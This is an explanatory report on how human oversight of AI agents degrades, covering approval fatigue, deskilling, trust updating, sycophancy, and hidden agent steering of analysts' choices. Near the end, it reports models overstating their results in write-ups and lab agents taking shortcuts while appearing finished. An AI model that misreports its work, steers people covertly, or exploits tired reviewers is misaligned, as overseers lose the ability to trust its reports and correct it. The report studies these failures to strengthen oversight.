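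A simple calculation shows how much checking would have to drop for Dell'Acqua's recruiters to do worse with a more accurate AI. Suppose, for simplicity, that every bad decision came from an AI error that the recruiter failed to correct, and that recruiters with the 75% system corrected half of its errors. They would have been wrong 12.5% of the time. Recruiters with the 85% system would have done worse only if they corrected fewer than one error in six. With the 99% system, a recruiter who accepted everything would have been wrong only 1% of the time. On these assumptions, the risky range is in the middle, where the AI is good enough for people to stop checking but still makes enough errors for checking to matter.

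This comparison is per step, but people give better agents more work. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that software engineers' code commits at Anthropic rose fivefold in six months. If an overseer has five times as many outputs to accept, the chance of an accepted error at each one must fall by 80% to keep the expected number of accepted errors the same.

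### Habits over months

People also change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied people who had signed up for Claude Code after September 19, 2025. New users let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, according to Blockchain News, and by their 750th session the share was above 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

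More automatic approval doesn't necessarily mean more trust. Claude Code asked about every action by default at the time, so part of the change may reflect users setting it up the way they had always wanted, as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* acknowledges. Users who reach 750 sessions are also unlikely to be typical of those who start. Some users may just be tired of the prompts. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, automatic approval was a factor in 80 of the 290 reports studied, and users had accepted the risk because the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts per session.

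The increase in interruptions suggests that experienced users have stopped approving each action in advance and instead watch the work and step in. If so, they catch no errors at the approval step and depend on later correction. That can work for a wrong date function, which an engineer can fix after it appears, but not for a deleted database. The interruption rate could also have risen because an agent that runs without approval does more in each turn, which gives the user more to object to. The rate doesn't measure how many interruptions stopped a real error.

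Anthropic announced in August that, by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Each rule is a single approval that covers every later command of the same kind. Anthropic also reported that, by then, 25% of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may only reflect fatigue.

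### More output than anyone can read

Even an overseer who never tired would run out of time to check agents' work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. Non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Hochstein (2026) gives the figures by department in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*. At an assumed 250 words a minute, a week of agent output would take 12 hours to read in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

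An engineer who read for a full 40-hour week would get through about 9% of that output. If errors were spread evenly and only reading could reveal them, she could catch at most about 9% of them, however alert she was. In practice she can do better by running tests and choosing what to read, and much of the output may not need reading. But it is hard to choose well when agents' requests give little sign of what matters. An Anthropic engineer quoted by Hochstein compared agents to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as for help with a bleeding finger. People are also under pressure to answer quickly, since Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that agents waiting for people accounted for 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions.

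More requests for approval could make a system less safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a guard that decides which of an agent's actions to send to a human reviewer. The simulated reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a fixed number of reviews, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, down to a floor of 20%. When that number was 25, 57% of dangerous actions got through if the guard sent every action to the reviewer, compared with 42% of them if it sent only the 64% of actions that looked riskiest.

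Turan assumed the fatigue and did not measure it, so the simulation shows what would follow if reviewers behaved this way. The simulated reviewer also starts out much more careful than Anthropic's testers were, so fatigue can worsen its reviews more. Limiting the number of requests would therefore probably help careful reviewers most.

### Does overseeing agents erode the skill it requires?

Fatigue passes after a rest, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using agents also does longer-lasting damage, which they summarize as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument builds on the "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less its operator practises the work, and the less prepared the operator is when the system fails. An engineer who has not written a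 date conversion in two years may read the function at step 7 carefully and still not think of time zones.

Mitchell and colleagues add a second step. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback, including signs of whether users approved the output. If tired or deskilled overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training on their approvals would favour confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Later outputs would then be harder to check for every user of the system. The effect would compound beyond a single chain, since approvals in one company's project could lead reviewers in another to catch fewer errors. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a possible loop and do not report a case of it.

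The evidence that people lose skill is suggestive but mostly indirect. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper with no new experiment. It cites developers' own accounts of struggling to stay engaged, and early evidence that people who write essays with a language model show less connectivity between brain regions. It also cites research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, the shortcut that lets the faulty date function through at step 20. Salerno and colleagues mention a study in which students with coding agents got further with their tasks at first but understood the code less well. These findings show that people understand less of the work when an AI system does it for them, but not that they have become worse at work they used to do well.

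Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that people evaluate a search engine's results but must authorise an agent's actions as they happen, and that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. The first difference is real, but it doesn't rule out adaptation. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt it more than new users do, which is slightly better evidence that people learn when to step in than that they lose the ability to.

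A much better test would be to measure the same overseers' catch rates before and after months of working with agents. Companies could plant known errors in an agent's output and record who catches them, a method Mitchell and colleagues recommend for spotting tired reviewers. If some overseers also spent part of each week doing the work without AI, comparing them with the others would show whether practice preserves the skill.

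## Does accepting one AI output change how people judge the next?

Approval fatigue depends on how many requests an overseer has handled, but their content can also affect how she judges the next one. She has reason to trust the next output more if the last one seemed to work, and less if it visibly failed. But she can learn only from the errors she notices. She may also start making the same mistakes as the agent, or pass her own on to it.

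### How trust should change after a success or a failure

Suppose an engineer believes that an agent is right with probability p, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had already seen S of its outputs. After c more successes and f failures, she should, by Bayes' rule (the standard rule for learning from evidence), put its accuracy at

(Sp + c) / (S + c + f).

If p is 80% and S is 10, one success raises her estimate to 82% and one failure lowers it to 73%. After the failure, she needs four successes in a row to get back to 80%. In general, making up for one failure takes p/(1 − p) successes, so an engineer who started at 98% would need 49. Trust in a reliable agent should therefore fall quickly and recover slowly.

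This works only if she knows which outputs were wrong. She counts any error she misses as a success, adding it to c instead of f. Suppose the billing agent gets 5% of its outputs wrong. If she catches 80% of the errors, she sees four failures per hundred outputs and comes to believe the agent is 96% accurate. If she catches only 20%, she sees one failure and believes it is 99% accurate. The fewer errors she catches, the less reason she sees to check, and if she then checks less, the agent will look better still, so her over-trust could grow even if the agent doesn't change.

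Under-trust can sustain itself in a similar way. If she sends back correct outputs and never learns they were correct, she counts them as failures and trusts the agent less than she should.

People learn how accurate an AI is more slowly than Bayes' rule implies. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about pictures, with ten trials of each. On every trial, participants either answered themselves or let an AI answer. They then saw the right answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time. The AI was right 30% of the time in grammar, 60% in travel and 90% on pictures. Participants' estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule implied. People with higher estimates were more likely to let the AI answer next time.

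That average combines two kinds of response. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that 67.3% of the estimates did not change at all after feedback, while the rest changed almost as much as the rule implied. Some people may have changed their minds slightly without entering a new number. Still, an overseer may see several errors before her trust changes.

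Trust also carried over between tasks. If a person's estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task, it was about 3 points higher at the start of the next. Part of this could be because trusting people give high estimates throughout. But participants did the tasks in random order, and the AI's accuracy in one task also predicted their estimates at the start of the next. Some carry-over is sensible when one system does several jobs, though in this experiment the AI's accuracy with pictures didn't predict its accuracy with grammar. Similarly, after an agent renames forty files correctly, people may trust it more than they should when it starts converting dates.

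The order in which people see an AI's successes and failures may affect their final estimate of its reliability, although by Bayes' rule it should make no difference. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026) cites an experiment in which people who saw a correct AI suggestion first relied on the AI more than people who saw a wrong one first. Biswas and colleagues cite another in which people often gave the most weight to the latest outcome, so it isn't clear whether first or recent impressions usually count for more.

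The order in which errors appear can matter even to someone who follows Bayes' rule, because trust affects what she notices. An engineer who finds an error at step 2 will probably read the next few outputs closely and find other errors in them. If the same error comes at step 40, after a long run of apparent successes, she is more likely to miss it and count it as another success.

### What happens when nobody reveals the errors?

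*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can learn that an AI is unreliable if nobody tells them when it is wrong. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four discussions, the model always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. The researchers used the fifth discussion to measure how much this record affected participants.

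The third of their four experiments is the most useful here because the researchers randomly assigned who got feedback. About half of the 420 students talked to the model, while the rest saw only a one-line hint. The fifth question was one each student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. The table gives the share of students who gave up their correct answer after talking to the model.

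| Model's record in the first four discussions | Students told the right answers | Students not told |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students who received feedback largely corrected their trust, and those who had seen the model fail four times were much less likely to follow it. Without feedback, the model's record made no reliable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance.

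Feedback made students warier of a model that had been wrong and, apparently, more trusting of one that had been right, so they did not become less trusting on average. Relying on a model with a perfect record is reasonable, but it makes people more likely to accept a later error, so verified successes can compound in the strict sense. The circular tests at step 20 of the billing example could have the same effect without any real success, because the engineer would see them pass and treat the date function as proven.

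Without feedback, errors seem to accumulate rather than compound. Students were about as likely to accept a fifth answer after four wrong ones as after four right ones, so errors went uncorrected but did not clearly multiply. The simple example above predicts something worse, because each unnoticed error should raise trust further. In an earlier experiment without feedback, Jones and colleagues found no systematic rise in trust over the five discussions. Trust started high and stayed there, and the model won 88% to 90% of the final arguments whatever its record. Five discussions may be too few to show growth, and trust had little room to rise.

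Students had some ability to spot bad advice. In the first four discussions of the third experiment, when the model disagreed with students who got no feedback, they accepted 81% of its right answers and 48% of its wrong ones. But resisting a wrong answer didn't make them more sceptical of the next answer. They may have needed proof that the model had been wrong, and an engineer who sends back a function because it looks odd often has no such proof.

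A good record also seems to matter more for an AI adviser than for a human one. In the fourth experiment, where everyone got feedback, an AI adviser won 90% of the final arguments if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. Human advisers with the same records won 51% and 45% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. In all four experiments, each discussion was about a separate puzzle, so the results show how trust carries forward but not how a wrong answer damages later work.

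### How far does trust fall, and does it recover?

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. To measure trust, they then asked participants to bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

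These reductions are modest. Someone who cared only about the average payoff would bid 50 cents times the chance of success they expected. If participants bid this way, they expected success rates of about 54% after one error and 42% after five. That is a fall of 12 points, while the displayed success rate fell by 40 points. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so some may have bid low because they doubted themselves. But the small response fits the slow learning that Biswas and colleagues found.

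Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to reduce trust more than errors on hard ones, because a tool that fails at something simple seems less predictable. The average bids were 23 and 25 cents, a difference that could be chance. Participants bid before seeing the tool's output, so the bids measure average trust and can't show whether participants had become better at telling good diagrams from bad ones. Participants also didn't learn how their own attempts had gone until the end, so the experiment couldn't measure recovery.

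Correcting an error doesn't necessarily restore the trust it damaged. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people play a student who gets a course schedule from a human adviser. In some versions, the adviser overlooked an invalid course, and either the adviser or an AI assistant then caught the mistake. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule, but people who had seen a mistake trusted the adviser less and were less willing to use the adviser again. They didn't trust the AI assistant more when it caught the mistake.

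This means that a later correction in a chain can fix the work but still leave people trusting it too little. If the billing engineer finds and repairs the date function, her client may doubt the rest of the migration more than it deserves. But the experiment covered a single conversation, and the AI was right whenever it intervened, so participants could not learn how the adviser or the AI performed over time.

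There is little evidence on how trust recovers after an error. Kim and colleagues cite research by Han and Ko (2025) in which a conspicuous error sharply reduced trust in AI-assisted advice and later corrections partly restored it. They also cite a 2024 study by Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves in which trust spread from stages of a workflow that people could evaluate to stages that they couldn't. Similarly, an engineer who can judge an agent's plan but not its database commands might trust the commands because the plan is good, and she would trust them too much if they were weaker than the plan.

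### Do people blame the right step?

Even a visible failure corrects people's trust only if they trace it to the right cause. In the experiments with feedback, participants learned immediately which answer was wrong. In a long chain, people often learn only that the result is bad. When the monthly totals don't match at step 31, the engineer may suspect the code that adds them up instead of the date function.

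Parakh and Feigh studied this problem in a naval battle game. They analysed 26 players, each of whom played six games. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, a player divided five aircraft between attacking the enemy's carrier and defending their own. One AI adviser advised on defence and another on attack. Each decision affected the situation at the next step, so the decisions formed a chain. The screen showed a running score, but not which decisions had produced it.

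Scores depended mainly on when players sent aircraft to defend. Sending them late and a few at a time worked best, but the defence adviser tended to recommend sending several at once as soon as the enemy arrived. After a bad game, many players kept the same approach to defence and delayed their attacks instead, though attack timing mattered less. They did this much less often after a good game. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players often blamed the wrong adviser.

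Players who delayed an attack may not have blamed the attack adviser at all, since keeping aircraft in reserve is a sensible way to strengthen a weak defence. Parakh and Feigh inferred blame from how people played, and did not analyse players' answers to questions about each adviser's mistakes. They also identified the best strategy from the scores in these games. With only 26 players, both that strategy and the size of the effect are uncertain.

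The experiment does not show that trust errors compound, because each game started afresh and the analysis compared one game with the next. It suggests that feedback about a final result is much less useful than feedback about each step. An overseer who blames the wrong step for a failure makes two trust errors, because she keeps trusting the faulty output and starts rejecting sound ones.

### Can an AI's errors change the overseer's own judgment?

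So far, this report has treated the overseer's trust as changing and her ability to judge an output as fixed. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) found that people who work with a biased AI can become more biased themselves. The researchers first showed 50 people sets of twelve faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on those answers, and it classified the sets as "sad" 65% of the time.

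A new group of 50 people judged the faces, saw the network's answer each time and could then change their own. They had answered "sad" 49.9% of the time while working alone. With the network, their initial answers, given before they saw the network's, were "sad" 50.7% of the time in the first block of trials and 61.4% in the last. Another group saw answers from people instead and showed no such shift.

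This is some of the best evidence for compounding in people. Participants' own answers grew more biased with exposure, even though they answered each set before seeing the AI's answer to it. An overseer affected this way would get worse at catching the agent's typical mistake because it would start to look right to her, and reading more carefully wouldn't necessarily help.

A further experiment suggests that errors have this effect when they consistently lean in one direction. Participants estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right, with help from three algorithms. One overstated the share by about 25 points on average, another made errors just as large but in no consistent direction, and the third was always accurate. People's own estimates rose by about 2 points with the biased algorithm, and by 5 points in a follow-up where 50 people used it for longer. The inconsistent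 algorithm produced no such bias. An agent that keeps treating local times as universal time might therefore change what an engineer regards as normal, while unrelated bugs probably wouldn't.

The accurate algorithm cut participants' average error on the task from 15.0 points to 13.5, so good outputs can improve an overseer's judgment as well as reassure her. The biased algorithm influenced participants as much as the accurate one did, but they believed it had influenced them less, so they would have had little reason to guard against it.

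Glickman and Sharot also found a shift with Stable Diffusion, a commercial image generator. After viewing its images of financial managers, 85% of which showed white men, people were more likely to pick a white man as the probable financial manager. Still, all these tasks called for quick or impressionistic judgments. An engineer can run code and an analyst can go back to the data, so both have more evidence to weigh against the AI's output than someone who has seen twelve faces for half a second.

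### What if the mistake starts with the overseer?

An AI can also repeat a person's own error back to them. The billing engineer might mistakenly tell the agent at the start that the old system stores times in universal time. The agent writes the date function to match. When she reviews it, she has almost no chance of catching the error because she is checking the function against the same mistaken belief.

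*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) looked for this pattern in 60 people working with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI system to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. Participants ranked items for an imagined survival situation, discussed the ranking with the assistant and then submitted a final version. Their first rankings included 2.21 items on average that experts would have left out. Each additional item of this kind in a participant's first ranking was associated with about 0.26 more in the assistant's advice.

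The researchers also measured error carryover, the share of a person's wrong items that the assistant repeated. Compared with no carryover, full carryover was associated with advice that scored 0.39 lower and a final ranking that scored 0.09 lower, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The drop in advice quality is partly true by definition, since advice that repeats wrong items is worse advice, so the drop in the final ranking is better evidence that people did worse because the assistant repeated their errors.

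Even that is only a correlation, because nobody planted the errors. The assistant might have chosen some of the same wrong items without hearing the person's ranking. People who held firmly to a mistake may have both pressed it on the assistant and kept it at the end. Showing compounding here would require an experiment that planted wrong items at random.

Training people to avoid the problem helped only a little. Halfway through, some participants received training in keeping their own assumptions out of their prompts and asking the assistant for criticism and evidence, while others received general advice on prompting. Compared with the general advice, the training did not reduce the overall carryover of errors, but it did make the assistant less likely to put a wrong item in exactly the same place as the user had.

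Agreement may also increase trust in the assistant. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a paper on AI and mental health, summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which found that sycophantic answers increased users' trust and dependence. If that holds for technical work, the engineer would trust the agent more after it agreed with her mistake about time zones, and might check its next output less carefully.

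People's errors can also feed back into AI systems if developers train on careless approvals, as Mitchell and colleagues warned. Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces was a small loop of this kind. Their network exaggerated people's bias, and they traced this to inaccurate labels. When they trained it on accurate labels with a 3-point bias added, its answers had a 3-point bias too. When they added the same bias to random labels, it answered "sad" every time. A simple image classifier may be a poor guide to how coding agents learn. But if the result carries over, approvals from overseers who barely read the work would be especially risky training data, because a small bias those overseers share could become a large one in the agent.

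## Do small deferrals in an analysis change its conclusion?

Many choices in a data analysis can't be tested for correctness the way a date function can, because competent people can make different, defensible choices. An analyst who lets an AI system make these choices may find each one too small to argue about, but together they can determine the conclusion.

Suppose a farming cooperative runs an advisory programme for some of its members and will extend it to everyone only if productivity rises by at least 3%. On the farms that signed up, yield per hectare rises by 5%, but operating costs rise by 3%. An analyst who measures productivity as yield per hectare finds a 5% gain and recommends the extension. If she measures it as yield per dollar of operating cost, she finds a gain of just under 2% and recommends against it. She also has to decide whether to estimate the gain for the farms that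 signed up or for all members. If 40% of members signed up, the others would gain only 1% per hectare, and all farms are the same size, the average gain per hectare is 2.6%, which is also below the 3% threshold.

Such an analysis is a chain because each choice limits what the analyst can find later. Once the analyst chooses to measure yield per hectare, no statistical method will account for costs. Four choices with two options each allow sixteen analyses of the same data, and the cooperative's board will probably read only one.

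### Fifty analysts and a hidden coin flip

The numbers in that example are made up, but the cooperative comes from an experiment. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports what happened when 50 analysts worked on such a case with an AI agent. According to Anthropic's summary, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), the study tested the assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

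All the analysts had experience in causal inference, the part of statistics that estimates what effect something had. They spent about an hour working with Claude Code, then recommended either extending the programme to every farm or ending it. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices they faced along the way. They could measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. They could compare farms after adjusting for their differences, or compare how much each group had changed over time. They could assess the full membership or only the enrolled farms, and count every farm equally or weight it by production.

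For each analyst, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour on each of these choices, and another flip set which recommendation it would favour. Hidden instructions gave the agent these preferences and required it to stay honest, not alter the data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on a German AI site, none of the analysts suspected that anyone had set the agent's position in advance.

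Analysts matched the agent's preference 86% of the time across the four analytical choices, compared with about half the time if they had ignored it. That is an average of 3.4 matches per analyst. If the choices were independent, 55% of analysts would match the agent on all four, and the share would be higher if some analysts defer more readily than others.

KIberblick reports that on 77% of the choices, the agent named its side before the analyst had taken one, and on 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Analysts who had already taken a side still switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other one, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed with them. People in the pooled reanalysis by Berger and colleagues gave up their own answers less readily, but they were mostly making quick judgments about single cases. In KIberblick, the agent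 also supplied arguments and did much of the work, which may be why analysts deferred to it more.

IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, says that none of research experience, education, self-rated expertise or trust in AI reliably affected how far analysts followed the agent. But the experiment had only fifty participants, so it could have missed small or moderate differences.

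### How the recommendation followed

The agent had less success when it argued for a recommendation directly. The share of analysts who recommended a given policy differed by 17 percentage points depending on the agent's assigned preference, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). The true effect could be anywhere from zero to more than 30 points.

This would be reassuring if the analysts had based their recommendations on their own figures. An analyst whose estimate shows a gain of 2% has good reason to resist an agent that wants to extend the programme, but the agent may have chosen the measure that produced the 2%. To see how much this mattered, Herdağdelen and colleagues tried to predict each recommendation from the agent's preferences on the four analytical choices alone. They were right 82% of the time, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation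 would have been right 61% of the time.

The gap between those figures is only about ten analysts, and the prediction was exploratory, not preregistered. The rule fits these fifty people but may do worse on another fifty. Still, it is easy to see how the choices led to the recommendation, because they changed the estimated gain and the board had asked for a gain of about 3% to 4%. Anyone who audited only the final step would have found that the agent had a modest influence, because it had exerted most of its influence earlier.

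Analysts could have broken the chain at the end by recommending something their estimate did not support. The agent's preference seemed to make this 23 points more common, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.110).

The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started, so early results could have influenced which tests they registered. This hardly matters for the analytical choices, which the agent's preference shifted by 72 points, but it is another reason not to rely on the borderline results.

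### Why a reviewer would find nothing wrong

Both options were defensible at every choice, so analysts who deferred to the agent did not make a trust error. Their code and calculations contained no mistakes for a reviewer to find. In the earlier arithmetic, the chance of an accepted error would be zero at each of these steps, but the conclusion would still have changed.

Deference like this does harm when the reader mistakes it for independent judgment. KIberblick reports that the agent chose the same five options in 91% of test runs when it had no assigned preferences. If the board hired five analysts to see whether they agreed, and all five used that agent, they might agree because of its defaults, and the board would take their agreement as confirmation. According to IT之家, the researchers warn that a whole field could reach a false consensus this way and that reviews of AI safety could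 lose some of their independence.

The agent may also have prevented many errors. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. Analysts were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so the groups may have differed in skill or motivation, but the gap is large and the agent probably accounts for some of it. A cooperative that worries mainly about seriously flawed analyses might reasonably accept an agent that influences close decisions, especially if the cooperative knows which decisions those were.

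The 86% figure is probably higher than it would be in everyday work. The agent had instructions to argue for one side, and it seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. Without those instructions, it might have presented the options more evenly. The analysts also knew the statistics but not the subject, and almost a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. Someone who has studied farms for a decade may have firmer views on how to measure a harvest.

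### What the analysts said about their reasons

Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions correctly, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

Leaving it out was not necessarily dishonest. Someone who has to explain why she used yield per hectare will give reasons for that measure, and a good argument is still good if it came from a machine. Herdağdelen and colleagues do not claim to know whether people were persuaded or just went along. Either way, if the coin had landed on the other side, most of them would presumably have defended the other option. They might well have been just as confident, since analysts who followed the agent every time were as confident in their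 recommendations as the rest.

An overseer's explanation of why she approved something is therefore weak evidence that she considered it carefully. Turner, a data scientist, worries about analyses that look sound but depend on judgment calls the analysts barely considered. Before he signs an analysis, he wants to be able to explain why each choice suits the question and how the conclusion might change under the alternatives. Explaining the alternatives is harder to fake than justifying the choice, because the agent never argued for them and so gave the analyst no argument to repeat.

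### When the accepted choice is wrong

In a different study, the agent's usual choice was clearly a mistake. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals at a large technology company think aloud while taking a data-science hiring test with a coding agent's help. They had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave the company. The dataset did not record who had left, as the instructions stated, so participants had to construct a substitute for that information.

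An agent left to itself tends to build the stand-in label from the same variables it then uses to make predictions, a flaw called label leakage. Suppose it labels everyone who works long hours and attends few meetings as a leaver, then trains a model on hours and meetings. The model will recover the labeling rule and score at least 90% for accuracy, but its predictions will provide no information about who actually leaves.

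Fifteen participants produced a trained model, and 11 of those models had the flaw. None of the 11 participants who built them noticed it, although four of them counted as experts in the study. Only two participants, both data scientists, spotted the flaw or deliberately avoided it.

This comes close to compounding in the strict sense. The accepted error survived to the end and also raised the accuracy score, which a reviewer would use to decide whether the model works. That makes the error less likely to be corrected later, as with the circular tests in the billing example.

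Some participants tried to check the work. One designer, who sent only two prompts, used the second to ask whether the prototype included everything the task required. Another participant had agents criticise one another. Both ended up with complete notebooks, but neither caught the leakage. The language model that the researchers used to suggest grades for the notebooks also sometimes missed the leakage, and human graders had to correct it.

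Participants who made more of the decisions themselves understood their models better (correlation 0.73) but finished less of the task (correlation −0.59). One of the two data scientists who dealt with the leakage could answer every question about the work but had completed only an eighth of the notebook. The company had originally given job candidates several days for this test, so the trade-off between understanding and completion might be milder with more time. Participants who trusted AI more were more confident in their work, although it was no more complete or valid than other participants' work.

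Ma and colleagues had no group that did the main task without an agent, and they describe their findings as hypotheses to test. People may be poor at this sort of checking whoever did the analysis. Later in the session, participants reviewed a flawed analysis without AI help. About 70% objected that it left out people who had not adopted the software being studied. Nobody noticed that it reported correlations of almost exactly zero and then discussed what a negative correlation would mean. Catching that required comparing a sentence with the number it described, which few people do unprompted.

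### Checkpoints in a literature review

One remedy is to make people stop and approve each stage. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Usable Is Not Enough*, built CoSLR, a system for systematic literature reviews, which follow a documented procedure to find and summarise the research on a question. AI agents draft each part, but the researcher must approve the search strategy and then select the papers before the system continues, and must approve the report before the system exports it.

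Sixty-three people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, tried the system for about 15 minutes, then rated how far they would trust AI-generated summaries without human checking. The average was 3.02 out of 5, the lowest for any of the positively worded questions, but 35% gave a rating of 4 or 5. People who expected the system to save them more time tended to give higher trust ratings (a correlation of 0.30).

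The survey measured only attitudes after a short trial. Islam and colleagues did not measure whether participants read what they approved, and nobody used a version without checkpoints, so we can't tell from the survey whether checkpoints make people more careful. At most, it shows that a sizeable minority can click through three checkpoints and still feel that summaries need no further checking.

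Even a careful researcher would find some errors hard to catch at the last checkpoint. If the search leaves out a common synonym, papers that use only that word never reach the second checkpoint, and nothing in the report shows that they exist. Fact-checking each sentence of the report would not reveal the gap, because every sentence could be true of the remaining papers. The researcher has the best chance of noticing it at the first checkpoint, where the search terms are the only thing to read.

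People checked much more closely in a biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did fieldwork for *The Oversight Fallacy*, their 2026 report for the research institute Data & Society. A team of biologists and computer scientists there tests coding agents on ordinary laboratory tasks, such as running an analysis or plotting a result, and examines the agents' logs as well as their output. In some cases, an agent appeared to have completed a task, but closer review showed that it had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data.

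Passi and Singh distinguish a method from an agent's "working". A method is an agreed way of doing a task, which other scientists can reproduce or dispute. An agent's working is the steps it took to reach the result, including any it improvised when something failed. Human scientists also leave judgments out of their papers, such as when they say they "removed outliers" without explaining how they decided which measurements were mistakes. But they can answer questions about that decision because they made it, whereas a scientist whose agent made it may not be able to.

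Their fieldwork doesn't show how often such failures occur or go unnoticed. The laboratory was also looking for failures, on tasks it had designed for that purpose, whereas a biologist who only wants the plot has less reason to open the logs.

### From one law firm to another

In the examples so far, everyone who accepted the work knew that an AI system had helped with it, but people further along a chain may not know this. *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in a federal court in California, shows what can happen when AI output passes between colleagues. Michael Wilner, a retired judge appointed by the court as special master to handle disputes over evidence, described the events in a May 2025 order.

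Two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented the plaintiff. A lawyer at Ellis George used several AI tools to outline a brief, and the outline contained false legal research. The lawyer sent it to K&L Gates, where colleagues worked it into the brief. They did not know it came from AI and did not ask. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations before the brief went to Wilner. About nine of its 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist.

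The lawyer at Ellis George relied on the AI tools, and the lawyers at K&L Gates relied on the lawyer at Ellis George. Their trust in a colleague was probably reasonable in general, but it was too high for this document, because they didn't know that AI had been used to prepare it, which would have given them reason to check it more carefully. The false citations changed little along the way, but they gained credibility at each stage, from a chatbot's answer to a colleague's outline to a filing by two established firms.

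Wilner wrote that the cited cases had persuaded or at least intrigued him, so he looked them up to learn more and could not find two of them. When he asked the lawyers about those two, K&L Gates sent a revised brief the same evening that removed both but still contained the other errors. Wilner did not learn that AI had produced the research, or that more of it was wrong, until he demanded a fuller explanation and received sworn statements and the original outline.

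The first correction failed because the lawyers treated the two citations as isolated mistakes. Errors from one source often occur together, so after finding two, the lawyers should have checked everything that came from the outline. Wilner struck the briefs and ordered the firms to pay about $31,000. He also admitted that he had nearly relied on the invented cases in a judicial order, where later readers would have had even less reason to doubt them.

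The example can't show how often this happens, because such a chain usually comes to light only if someone catches the error. This error was also easy to confirm, since Wilner could check whether a cited case existed without help from the people who had written the brief. If the outline had instead left out a real case that favoured State Farm, he would have had no citation to look up.

### What the reader of a report is not shown

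According to Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, a November 2026 summary of interviews with 17 scientists, a researcher who hands an analysis to an agent needs to know which methods it used, which files it accessed and whether someone can reproduce the results. A researcher short of time is likely to get much of this from the agent's own report. If the report is wrong, she may approve an analysis she would have rejected had she seen the work itself.

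Agents' reports can make results look better than they are. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked AI models to invent a method for training other models and compared the results with a recent method that human researchers had developed. Of the two models that did not already know the human method, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their write-ups, which Epoch AI could tell by comparing them with the human method. A manager who commissions new research has no such benchmark and may plan the next project around the write-up.

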